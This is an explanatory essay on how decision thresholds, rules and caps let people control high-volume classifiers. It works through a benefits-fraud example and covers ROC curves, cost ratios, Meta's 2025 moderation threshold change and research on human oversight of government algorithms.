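# Thresholds, Rules and Operating Points as the Place of Human Control over High-Volume Classifiers

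## What is a decision threshold, and what does moving it do?

A decision threshold, or cutoff, is the score at or above which an automated system acts on a case. Banks use such systems to pick out suspicious payments, welfare offices to pick out claims for checking, hospitals to pick out scans that need a second look, and police forces to pick out faces that resemble a suspect's. Each system uses a classifier, which is software that sorts cases into groups, usually two, such as "check" and "leave alone". Most classifiers give each case a numerical score and then compare it with a threshold fixed in advance.

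Large classifiers handle thousands or millions of cases, more than any staff could read. People therefore influence these systems mostly by setting the threshold, writing the rule the system follows, or limiting how many cases it may flag. How much control this gives them over the outcome is an open question, and the answer depends partly on what a threshold can change.

### From data to action

A benefits office might use a model to find fraudulent claims. The model is a formula fitted to past claims whose outcome the office knows. One new claim lists the claimant's declared income, household size, a recent change of address, and a bank account that two other claimants also use. From these data, the model calculates a score of 0.4, meaning an estimated 40% chance of fraud. The office has set its threshold at 0.4, and the system holds the payment for any claim that scores at or above it,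 so this claim goes on an investigator's list. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would have paid the same claim straight away.

Programmers treat estimating a probability and deciding whether to act on it as separate problems. scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a page in the manual of a popular machine-learning library, compares them to asking how likely rain is and whether to take an umbrella. By default, the library flags a case when its probability exceeds 0.5, and the manual warns that this is a poor choice for most uses. In the manual's example, an insurance company does best with a threshold of about 0.02. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) classes the threshold as a decision parameter, not a model parameter, meaning that training the model does not determine where to set it.

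Now suppose the office scores 1,000 claims, of which 100 are fraudulent. To keep the arithmetic simple, the model gives only five different scores.

| Score | Claims | Fraudulent | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.40 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.10 | 200 | 20 | 180 |
| 0.05 | 200 | 10 | 190 |
| 0.02 | 500 | 10 | 490 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

With the threshold at 0.4, the system flags the 100 claims in the top two rows. Of these, 60 are fraudulent (true positives) and 40 are honest (false positives). Of the 900 claims it doesn't flag, 40 are fraudulent (false negatives, or misses) and 860 are honest (true negatives).

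These counts give several rates that are easy to confuse because they have different denominators. Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of all claims that are fraudulent, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. The true positive rate, also called sensitivity, is the share of fraudulent claims that the system flags, here 60 of 100, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of honest claims that it flags, here 40 of 900, or 4.4%. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, here 60 of the 100 flagged, or 60%. The same 40 claims are therefore 4.4% of honest claims and 40% of flagged claims.

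Precision also depends on prevalence, unlike the two error rates. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a tutorial, gives the example of a classifier that catches 68% of positive cases and wrongly flags 4% of negative ones. At the same threshold, its precision is 94% when half of all cases are positive and 47% when 5% are.

### Moving the threshold

If the benefits office lowers its threshold from 0.4 to 0.1, the model and the claims' scores stay the same, but the office now flags 300 claims. The number of frauds it misses falls from 40 to 20, while the number of honest claims it flags rises from 40 to 220. If the office raises the threshold to 0.8, it flags only 50 claims, 10 of them honest, and misses 60 frauds.

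| Threshold | Flags | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | Honest claims flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 50 | 40 | 60 | 10 | 40% | 1.1% | 80% |
| 0.40 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60% | 4.4% | 60% |
| 0.10 | 300 | 80 | 20 | 220 | 80% | 24.4% | 27% |

Each row is an operating point: the pair of error rates that the system has at the threshold in use. (The miss rate is 100% minus the true positive rate, so the table leaves it out.)

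Moving the threshold to reduce one error increases the other because the two groups overlap. *Better Decisions through Science* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with a simplified test for glaucoma, an eye disease that tends to raise the pressure inside the eye. In the example, every eye with a pressure below 10 is healthy and every eye above 40 is diseased, but a reading in between may come from either. A cutoff of 20 finds 90% of the diseased eyes but also flags half of the healthy ones. A cutoff of 35 flags very few healthy eyes but misses more than half of the diseased ones. No cutoff between 10 and 40 avoids both errors, because some healthy eyes have higher pressures than some diseased ones.

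The same counts can be made from real records. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) describes the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, which scores psychiatric offenders on 12 variables. Researchers tested it on more than 600 men from a maximum-security hospital in Canada and split them into high and low scorers. Over an average of about seven years after discharge, 115 of the 209 high scorers and 76 of the 409 low scorers committed a new violent offence. If "high" counts as a flag, the guide flagged 60% of the men who went on to be violent and 22% of those who did not, with a precision of 55%. Splitting the same scores at a different point would have changed all three figures.

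The share of all decisions that are correct is a poor guide to the effects of moving a threshold. At a threshold of 0.4, the benefits office decides 920 of its 1,000 claims correctly, but it would decide 900 correctly if it flagged nobody. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of risk assessment tools in criminal courts, points out that if fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a tool that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time.

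### The curve and the point

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The benefits office's curve runs from the bottom left, where the office flags nobody, to the top right, where it flags everyone. In between, it passes through a false positive rate of 1.1% and a true positive rate of 40%, then 4.4% and 60%, then 24.4% and 80%. The curve climbs steeply and then flattens because the first 40 frauds come with 10 false positives, the next 20 with another 30, and the 20 after that with another 180. A system that scored claims at random would produce a straight diagonal, because it would flag frauds and honest claims at equal rates.

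The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes the whole graph in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen fraud has a higher score than a randomly chosen honest claim, with ties counting as half. For the 1,000 claims it is about 0.86, on a scale where random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six tools that American courts use before trial, with AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. Because the AUC covers all thresholds at once, it is the same whether the office flags 50 claims or 300, and it doesn't show how many honest people will get a flag.

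It also does not show whether the scores are calibrated, which would mean that about 20% of the cases scored 0.2 turn out positive, and likewise for other scores. The invented model is perfectly calibrated, since 40 of the 50 claims scored 0.8 are frauds, 20 of the 50 scored 0.4 are, and so on down the table. If a programmer halved every score, the order of the claims would stay the same, and so would the ROC curve and the AUC. But 80% of the claims now scored 0.4 would be fraudulent, and a threshold left at 0.4 would flag 50 claims instead of 100. According to *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026), a guide to such measures, good calibration on one set of test cases does not guarantee calibration on a different mix of cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say that very few studies of court risk tools report calibration.

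A threshold sets a point on the curve. Only better evidence, or a better way of combining it, raises the curve. Swets and colleagues report an experiment in which six general radiologists read 118 mammograms in their usual way. Months later they read the same images again with a checklist of features that specialists had helped to draw up and a computed probability of cancer for each case. Their AUC rose from 0.81 to 0.87. At a false positive rate of 20%, they found 67% of the cancers unaided and 80% with help. With the same help, a stricter threshold would have kept detection at 67% and cut the false positive rate from 20% to 8%. In a hospital where 320 of every 1,000 such cases are cancer, the help would mean either 42 more cancers found or 82 fewer false alarms per 1,000 cases.

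Moving a threshold never yields a choice like that. In another mammogram example from the article, lowering the threshold from a 5% to a 2% probability of cancer raises detection from 80% to 95% and false positives from 20% to 50%. If two clinics reported those two pairs of figures, an outsider without the curve could not tell whether one clinic was more skilled or just used a lower threshold.

### Thresholds, fixed rules and caps

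A decision rule is an instruction that turns data or scores into an action, and a score threshold is one kind of decision rule. Some systems have several thresholds. In an example from Swets and colleagues, university admissions committees generally admit applicants whose predicted grades exceed one level, reject those below a lower level, and read the files of those in between.

An office can also work without a score. It might flag every claim whose declared income is more than 10% below the income in the tax records. The 10% is a kind of cutoff, but it applies to a fact about the claim rather than an estimate of fraud. If this rule flags 120 of the 1,000 claims and 50 of those are fraudulent, its true positive rate is 50% and its false positive rate is 7.8%. These rates give a single point on the ROC graph, somewhat below the model's curve. The office has to rewrite the rule to reach another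 point.

Whether a system uses rules or scores depends little on how advanced its software is. The Public Safety Assessment, a prominent American pretrial tool, adds up points for nine factors. The points appear to be statistical weights rounded to whole numbers to make the addition easy. The total is a score, so turning it into a decision requires a threshold, just as it would with a neural network's output.

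The third setting is a cap on the number of flags, which fixes the workload and lets the effective threshold vary. The office might tell the system to list the 100 highest-scoring claims each week. With the 1,000 claims above, this gives the same list as a threshold of 0.4. If 80 new claims score 0.8 and 60 score 0.4 the following week, a threshold of 0.4 flags 140 claims, while the cap still flags 100. Only 20 of the 60 claims at 0.4 then make the list, and the system has to choose them by something other than the score, perhaps the order of arrival.

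*Partial VOROS* (2025), a paper on measuring classifiers under practical constraints, draws two limits of this kind on the ROC graph, a cap and a minimum precision. If the prevalence is *p* and precision must be at least *α*, the true positive rate must be at least *α*(1 − *p*) / ((1 − *α*)*p*) times the false positive rate. For the benefits office, where *p* is 0.1, requiring at least half of all flags to be correct makes this multiple 9. The threshold of 0.4 passes, since its true positive rate of 60% is 13.5 times its false positive rate of 4.4%. The threshold of 0.1 fails, with a multiple of about 3.3. The precision requirement rules out part of the ROC curve without changing how the model ranks claims.

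### Where the idea came from

The terms "hit", "miss" and "false alarm" seem to come from Second World War work on radar and sonar, where an operator might have to judge whether a faint return was an enemy submarine that warranted a depth charge (Ashby and Wenger, 2023, *Statistical decision theory*). Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and in the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group developed the mathematics in the early 1950s.

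In *The theory of signal detectability*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) posed the Michigan version of the problem, in which an observer receives a varying voltage for a set time and must say whether it is pure noise or noise with a signal in it. They showed that the best receiver computes a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that voltage is with a signal present than with noise alone. The observer reports a signal when the ratio exceeds an "operating level". The theory specifies the receiver, but the observer has to choose the level, based on the false alarms allowed, how common signals are, and how much each error matters.

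Tanner and Swets (1954), in *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, applied the idea to people watching for spots of light on a plain background. Psychologists had long assumed a fixed sensory threshold, a strength below which a person does not perceive a stimulus. The new account, signal detection theory, replaced this threshold with a criterion that the observer sets and can move. Experiments support treating the criterion as separate from the ability to detect a signal. Ashby and Wenger report that a stronger signal mostly changes how well people tell signal from noise, while a change in rewards and penalties mostly changes their criterion.

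A memory test described in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* shows why the distinction matters for measurement. Two people try to recognise faces they have seen before. The first correctly identifies 84% of the old faces as old and 84% of the new ones as new. The second recognises 98% of the old faces but also "recognises" half of the new ones, and so looks worse, with an average accuracy of 74%. Signal detection theory measures ability by *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate), where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Both people score about 2. If the theory's assumptions hold (bell-shaped memory signals with equal spread), their memories are equally good, and the second person is just more willing to say yes.

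Medicine took up ROC analysis in the 1970s and 1980s, and it is now a standard tool in machine learning. John Swets thought that practitioners had learned to measure accuracy but had neglected the choice of threshold. In *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, Swets (1992) argued that many important fields did not appreciate even the concept of adjusting a threshold to the situation. His two examples were the search for dangerous flaws in aircraft structures and blood tests for HIV. Swets and colleagues returned to both in 2000, when better confirmatory tests had already made false HIV diagnoses rare. They wrote that the approved first-stage tests differed in their thresholds for no good reason. Laboratories had set those thresholds to screen donated blood, then kept them when they began testing people, including low-risk donors, military recruits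 and visitors to methadone clinics.

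## Why would human judgment act through settings and not through cases?

Suppose a system makes one million decisions a day and a person spends one minute checking each. The checking takes 16,667 hours a day, which is work for 2,083 people reading for eight hours without a break, or about 2,900 if each works five days a week. A large company could pay that many people, but a minute is long enough to glance at a photograph and far too short to go through a benefits file. At an hour per file, the same million decisions would need 175,000 people working five days a week. Evelyn Douek (2021), in *Governing Online Speech*, puts uploads to YouTube at 500 hours every minute, so watching everything once would take 90,000 people working eight-hour shifts every day of the year.

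Agencies can still have staff read some of the cases. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that computers decide about 90% of the 11 million tax returns the Dutch submit each year. Officials handle the rest, roughly a million returns. But fraud-risk rules written in advance select those returns, so whoever writes the rules affects all 11 million, while an official affects only the returns they are given.

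The central claim about high-volume systems is that people control the outcomes mainly through settings, and much less by judging cases. Scholars of public administration were making versions of this claim long before machine learning was common.

### Judging an agency by its errors

*Bureaucratic Justice* (1983), by the administrative law scholar Jerry Mashaw, studies how the US Social Security Administration decides claims for disability benefits. A court asks whether the agency got one claimant's case right, but Mashaw asked how it should perform across all its claims, given that some decisions will be wrong whatever it does and every extra check costs money. Under the model he called bureaucratic rationality, a good system minimizes the combined cost of its errors and its procedures. Managers work towards that through instructions, training and quality checks.

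Two offices could each decide 10,000 claims and get 500 wrong. The first might wrongly refuse 450 people and wrongly pay 50, while the second wrongly refuses 50 and wrongly pays 450. The offices would be equally accurate, but their patterns of error would reflect very different policies. A judge who hears one appeal at a time would struggle to tell the offices apart, and would rarely see claimants who were wrongly paid, because few people appeal a decision to pay them.

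Federal courts also review only about 3% of the decisions made by Social Security's administrative judges, and about 0.03% of those made by the office that hears Medicare appeals, according to the law review article *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication*. The article treats Mashaw's work as perhaps the most important source of doubt about whether such review improves an agency.

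Mashaw saw efficiency as only one kind of justice. Alongside bureaucratic rationality, he described a model of professional care, in which an expert serves a client, and a model closer to a trial, in which a claimant asserts a right before a neutral judge. A low error rate does not resolve the complaint of someone whose strong claim was refused.

### From officials to designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traced what happened to individual judgment when Dutch agencies bought computers. "Street-level" comes from the political scientist Michael Lipsky, who coined the term "street-level bureaucrats" for the police officers, welfare workers and other officials who deal with the public directly and, in practice, decide much of what a policy means.

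Student grants once depended on officials of this kind. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, phoned students to ask how they were getting on, and gave women less than men because women could sew their own clothes. The head of the department might see a student arrive by car and conclude that the student could afford university. The department began using computers in the mid-1960s. By the early 1980s, the officials did little more than accept or reject computer-generated decisions. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the forms and the decisions were automated. A person assessed an application only if the student objected.

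Speeding fines changed more abruptly. Until 1990, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and a judge made the final decision. Since then, cameras have photographed number plates and a computer has sent out fixed fines. Under the 1990 system, prosecutors can no longer reduce a fine when a driver proves that a road sign was missing.

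Bovens and Zouridis argued that discretion had moved to the people who designed the systems. They had to decide what the law's vague terms meant in code, which definitions to use and which databases to connect, and each choice applied to every student or driver. The designers of the student grant system built one reading of the travel-expense rules into the software, and an administrative court rejected that reading.

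Uniform rules ended the sewing discount, but they also left nobody to deal with facts that the designers had not provided for, such as the missing sign, so the same mistake recurs in every similar case. Bovens and Zouridis proposed hardship clauses, which allow staff to depart from a rule when its result is plainly unjust, and panels of citizens whose experience would help designers revise the rule. Under the clauses, a person looks at the case again only after the citizen has noticed the error and complained. The panels could do more, since a better rule also helps people who never complain.

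Later research suggests that not all the discretion moved. Zouridis and colleagues describe a study of inspectors who found strategic ways to keep their freedom after new enforcement software arrived. They also cite Jorna and Wagenaar (2007), who concluded that front-line discretion had become hidden. Staff who enter the facts can still influence the result. A benefits clerk might record a claimant's change of address as the correction of a typing error, which would lower the fraud score without changing the threshold. Staff have fewer chances to do this as agencies take their data directly from each other. In 2014 the Dutch computer system decided 77% of child benefit applications, starting from birth records that municipalities had already filed.

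### Choosing which mistakes to make

Douek brought a similar argument to social media. In March 2020 Facebook banned advertisements for medical face masks to stop people profiteering from the pandemic. Its filters obstructed volunteers who were sewing masks for hospitals, while scammers' advertisements still got through. Loosening the filters would have helped both the volunteers and the scammers. Douek argues that a company writing such a rule has to decide how fast to act and which mistakes it prefers, as well as whether the rule is a good idea.

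Legal systems have always chosen which errors to tolerate, for instance when they set the burden of proof. American free speech law tolerates a good deal of harmful speech to avoid suppressing protected speech. Douek wants platforms and regulators to make this choice openly and to weigh the harms of both kinds of error. She thinks breaking up the largest platforms would not remove the need to choose, because the total volume of speech would keep growing.

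Douek (2022) argues in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* that giving users ever more rights to contest single removals produces "accountability theatre", because the key decisions come before any individual case. In her earlier article, she writes that people make those decisions by telling the filters what to look for, and so remain in control of online speech, or at least that they should.

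### Can people correct the system one case at a time?

As a compromise, many governments let an algorithm advise and an official make the final decision. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) covers 41 laws and policy documents on human oversight. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, fourteen stress the official's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" oversight without defining the word precisely.

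Green found little evidence that officials can do what these policies expect. People tend to defer to automated advice, even after training and explicit instructions to check it, a tendency known as automation bias. When they do override the advice, they often do so in the wrong cases. Police in London judged matches from a live face recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, frequently override recommendations to release defendants, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining the algorithm's output has not helped much, and in some experiments it made people trust wrong recommendations more.

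Staff who screen reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors, so human review of individual cases does not always fail. Green gives this result less weight than the larger body of contrary findings.

A right to human review after the decision helps only people who know about it and have the means to use it, and by then they have already suffered the harm. Hardship clauses have the same problem. Green also worries that staff will be blamed when something goes wrong because they are the nearest people to hold responsible, even though managers and suppliers chose the system. Austria's employment service, for example, praises its algorithm for objectivity and precision but answers critics by calling it only a second opinion that staff review.

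All this weakens the case for having a person review every output, but it doesn't show that people choose thresholds well. The research covers judges, police officers and volunteers in experiments who received an algorithm's advice on a particular case, and a manager picking a cutoff may make different mistakes. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to produce evidence that any human oversight works, and to win public approval before they start. He doesn't propose better settings as the remedy. He argues that if officials can trust an algorithm only by overriding it often, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

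### Meta's change of January 2025

In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that Meta would require much higher confidence from its filters before they removed a post from Facebook or Instagram. He called this a tradeoff and said that Meta would catch "less bad stuff".

The volume of removals and mistakes makes a single setting appealing. In December 2024 Meta was removing millions of posts a day, and one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). Even at two million removals a day, that would mean 200,000 to 400,000 mistakes. By the end of March 2025 Meta had halved its mistakes in the United States. By the summer it had cut them by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

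The higher threshold was not the only cause of the improvement, because Meta's figures show the combined effect of several changes. Meta also switched off some error-prone filters, added signals to others, and required several layers of review before certain removals. For less serious violations, it relied more on users' reports.

Removing fewer posts also reduces the number of mistakes, even if the filters are no more accurate than before. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reported that Meta took down 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, against 7.4 million a year earlier, and acted on 5.1 million for bullying, against 7.9 million. These falls of 54% and 35% cover both platforms and a full year, so they don't line up exactly with the American figures, but some of the improvement probably came from acting on fewer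 posts.

Precision would help to separate the two effects. Meta first published a worldwide figure in December 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. At those rates, Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* counted over 36.5 million mistaken removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. By mid-2026 precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The rough estimate for December 2024 implies precision of 80% to 90%. If the figures are comparable, precision improved by much less than the 75% fall in American mistakes might suggest.

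Meta tracks the harmful posts that stay up by estimating what share of all views go to violating content. Removing posts lowers this share, which Meta calls "prevalence", so it is not the base rate. Prevalence barely changed in most categories after January 2025, but it changed more for violent and graphic content on Facebook, as Meta's successive reports show, including *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

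| Quarter | Share of views on Facebook | Meta's explanation of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such posts, and the work to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the reviewers who label samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
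| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the real world |

Meta also attributed a rise in the second quarter of 2025 to its efforts to reduce mistakes, and said it had taken steps to counter the rise. Zuckerberg had predicted this tradeoff. But the apparent tripling over eighteen months cannot be used to measure the size of the tradeoff, because the labelling changed partway through.

### Targets, labels and thresholds

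The change in labelling suggests that the threshold may not be the main control, since new training for reviewers moved the reported figure more than the first months of the new enforcement policy had. SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Beirut, similarly objected to Meta's stable early figures because the January changes also affected how Meta assesses violations such as hate speech. If the rules now permit a post, it cannot be counted as a violation that the filters missed.

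The same thing could happen at the benefits office with 1,000 claims. At a threshold of 0.4, the office flags 100 claims, 60 of them fraudulent. Suppose that 25 of those 60 claimants had only misunderstood the form, and the office decides that a misunderstanding is not fraud. Precision falls from 60% to 35%, although the scores and the threshold have not changed. A model trained on the old labels will keep giving high scores to people who misunderstand the form, wherever the manager sets the threshold.

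Defenders of the central claim can reply that people also choose targets and labels in advance and for every case. Bovens and Zouridis were writing more about definitions than cutoffs. This reply preserves the claim about settings in general, but it makes the threshold only one setting among several. Much of the control then belongs to whoever decided what counts as fraud, perhaps years earlier and in another organisation, and the manager who can move the cutoff has only the remaining control.

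### Reading cases to check the setting

Setting a threshold gives a manager little control unless the manager can find out what effect it has. Late in 2025 a software bug at Meta briefly more than doubled the number of false positives, though nobody had decided to accept more of them. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company estimates precision from samples of posts it has acted on, so the measure can reveal a fault like that but not the violations a classifier misses. A filter that removed only ten posts, all obvious violations, would have a precision of 100% even if it left a million other violations in place.

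People therefore still have to read individual cases, but only a small sample of them. If 10% of removals are mistakes, a random sample of 1,000 removals will usually give an estimate within two percentage points of the truth. At a minute each, one person can read the sample in about 17 hours, compared with 16,667 hours for the full million. Misses take more work to estimate because they are rare among the posts that remain. If violent content accounts for 0.2% of views, a random sample of 1,000 views will include about two examples.

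Sampling also depends on the labels. Meta sometimes has two people review a post and brings in a third if they disagree. This catches careless errors but not a bad definition, because all three reviewers apply the same one.

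## What does a threshold say about the relative cost of the two errors?

Anyone who picks a threshold also decides, knowingly or not, how many false positives to accept for each miss avoided. A short calculation gives this number. It can derive a threshold from the relative harm of the two errors, or work back from a threshold to the relative harm it implies.

### The formula

Take a claim at the benefits office with a probability *p* of being fraudulent. If the office holds the payment, the claimant is honest with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>FP</sub>, where *C*<sub>FP</sub> is the cost of a false positive. If the office pays, the expected cost is *p* × *C*<sub>FN</sub>, where *C*<sub>FN</sub> is the cost of a miss. The office does better to hold the payment when

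*p* × *C*<sub>FN</sub> > (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>FP</sub>

The two sides are equal when *p* is at the threshold

*t* = *C*<sub>FP</sub> / (*C*<sub>FP</sub> + *C*<sub>FN</sub>)

If a missed fraud costs $900 and a wrongly held payment costs $100, the threshold is 0.1. Costs of $9 and $1 give the same threshold, because it depends only on the ratio of the two costs.

A threshold of *t* implies that a miss is (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a false positive. At a threshold of 0.5 the two errors are equally bad, and at 0.1 a miss is nine times as bad. At 0.8 the ratio is 0.25, so a wrongly held payment is four times as bad as a missed fraud.

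The physicians Pauker and Kassirer seem to have been the first to publish this formula, in 1975, for the choice between treating a patient and waiting, according to Dominitz and Manski's *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2026). Elkan derived the same threshold for machine learning in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001).

The exchange rate compares the errors that moving the threshold would add and remove, not the total errors. At a threshold of 0.4, the benefits office makes 40 false positives and 40 misses, but these equal totals don't mean that it weights the two errors equally. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would catch 20 more frauds and flag 180 more honest claims, or nine for each extra fraud caught. Raising it to 0.8 would spare 30 honest claimants and miss 20 more frauds, or 1.5 claimants spared for each extra miss. If the office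 rejects both changes after weighing the two errors, it must think a miss is between 1.5 and 9 times as bad as a false positive.

The simple formula also assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. In Elkan's general version, *C*<sub>FP</sub> is how much worse it is to flag a negative case than to leave it alone, and *C*<sub>FN</sub> is how much worse it is to leave a positive case alone than to flag it. One of Elkan's examples is a bank deciding whether to refuse a credit card payment. Refusing an honest payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20 because it may prevent further fraud. Approving an honest payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $10 payment when the chance of fraud exceeds 40%, a $100 payment at 15%, and a $1,000 payment at just under 4%, so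 a single threshold would be wrong for most payments. The scikit-learn manual has a similar example, in which a programmer supplies a cost that depends on the size of each transaction and the software searches for the best cutoff.

### What the usual defaults imply

Many thresholds come from convention rather than from an estimate of how much worse one error is than the other. The most common is 0.5, which is right if every mistake counts the same. *Machine learning models for decision making in Python*, a post on the statistics blog Casual Inference, works through a cancer test in which a missed tumour scores −100, a needless referral −1, a tumour found +1, and a healthy patient left alone 0. These scores give a threshold of 1/102, or about 1%. With the default of 0.5, a patient with a 40% chance of cancer would get no referral.

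Analysts also choose thresholds from the data, often by maximizing the Youden index, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. The benefits office has 100 fraudulent claims and 900 honest ones, so flagging one more claim with probability *p* of fraud adds, on average, *p*/100 to the true positive rate and (1 − *p*)/900 to the false positive rate. The index rises only if *p* is above 0.1, which is the prevalence. The same rule holds for calibrated scores at any prevalence, so the Youden index implies an exchange rate of 9 when 10% of claims are fraudulent and 99 when 1% are, even if the office's view of how bad fraud is stays the same.

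The F1 score, another common target, is twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of all flags and all positive cases. Flagging another claim that has probability *p* of being positive adds 2*p* to the numerator, on average, and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if *p* is more than half the current F1. The threshold that maximizes F1 is therefore half the maximum F1. A more accurate model has a higher maximum F1 and so a higher threshold, so improving the model lowers the implied cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. In a fraud example from *Cost-Based Decision Thresholds*, an online tutorial, the cutoff that maximizes F1 is about 0.15. If the scores are calibrated, this cutoff implies that a missed fraud costs between five and six times as much as a false alarm.

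For the benefits office, the three methods give very different exchange rates from the same model and the same claims.

| Method | Threshold | False positives accepted to avoid one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.5 | 1 |
| Best F1 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Youden index | 0.1 | 9 |

Expert panels don't always explain their thresholds either. American guidelines recommend considering preventive treatment for women whose predicted five-year risk of breast cancer is above about 1.7%. This implies that failing to treat a woman who will develop cancer is about 58 times as bad as treating one who won't. Dominitz and Manski searched the guideline's documentation for the reasoning behind the threshold and did not find it.

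### Comparing systems at a stated exchange rate

A stated exchange rate between the two errors can also help people judge whether a system is worth using. Vickers and Elkin proposed a way to do this in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They wanted a measure that reflected clinical consequences, unlike accuracy, but needed no data beyond the model's test cases.

The measure is called net benefit. For *n* cases,

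net benefit = (true positives / *n*) − (false positives / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

The last factor is the reciprocal of the exchange rate. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, a later article, gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. He considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, so each unnecessary biopsy offsets a quarter of the benefit of finding one cancer.

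A decision curve plots a model's net benefit over a range of thresholds and compares it with two options that need no model: treating everyone and treating no one. The table makes this comparison for the benefits office, with net benefit in frauds per 1,000 claims. Checking no one always has a net benefit of zero. The table includes the office's rule about under-declared income, which catches 50 frauds and flags 70 honest claims.

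| Threshold | Exchange rate | Check everyone | Income rule | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 53 | 46 | 68 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 0 | 42 | 56 |
| 0.40 | 1.5 | −500 | 3 | 33 |
| 0.50 | 1 | −800 | −20 | 30 |

The model is best in every row, but the income rule is useful only in the middle of the table. If a missed fraud is 19 times as bad as a false positive, the office would do better to check everyone than to use the rule, and if the two errors are equally bad, it would do better to check no one. The rule's error rates are the same in every row, so they aren't enough to decide whether the office should use it.

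The method is most helpful when other measures conflict. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and colleagues, 2023) describes two models of prostate cancer risk, one with a higher AUC (0.67 versus 0.61) but worse calibration. A doctor cannot tell from those facts which model leads to better decisions about biopsies. Net benefit shows which model is better at each threshold, although somebody still has to decide which thresholds are reasonable.

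### Asking people for the ratio

Unlike a patient, who can state a personal exchange rate between the two errors, a public agency needs one rate for everybody. The statistician Richard Berk and colleagues worked with Philadelphia's probation department to forecast which people under its supervision would be charged with murder or attempted murder within two years. They counted a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm, which corresponds to a threshold of 1/11, or about 9%. They built this ratio into the model's training rather than adding a cutoff afterwards. The department wanted the forecasts to decide whom to supervise more closely. A ratio of ten may be defensible when a forecast leads to extra appointments with a probation officer, but indefensible when the same forecast leads to jail.

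The most ambitious attempt to measure the ratio is Stevenson and Mayson's *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (2022), which compares time in jail with being the victim of a crime. American courts may detain people before trial when the public's interest in safety outweighs the defendant's interest in liberty, but the law does not specify how to weigh them. Economists usually put such harms into dollars, which distorts the comparison because a rich person can pay more than a poor one to avoid the same harm. Stevenson and Mayson instead asked people to imagine suffering both harms. For example, they asked how much time in jail would be as bad as a burglary, and whether people would choose a month in jail or a burglary.

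The median respondent considered one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. Answers were similar across race, gender and social class, and among people who had been in jail or been victims of crime.

These answers lead to a much higher threshold than the simple formula would give. If a month in jail is as bad as an assault, the two errors are equally bad and the simple formula gives a threshold of 50%. But jail also harms the person who would have committed the assault. Stevenson and Mayson argue that this harm must count in full, because the law forbids punishment before trial. Detaining that person for a month then does as much harm as it prevents, so the threshold rises to 100%. Detention for a month could be justified only if the person was certain to commit an assault or likely to do something worse.

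No existing tool comes near this. In studies of one widely used tool, people in the highest risk group had a 2.5% chance of arrest for a violent offence within a month, so a court would have to detain 40 of them for a month to prevent one such arrest. Arrests undercount offences, but even if there were four violent offences for every arrest, the court would have to detain ten people to prevent one offence.

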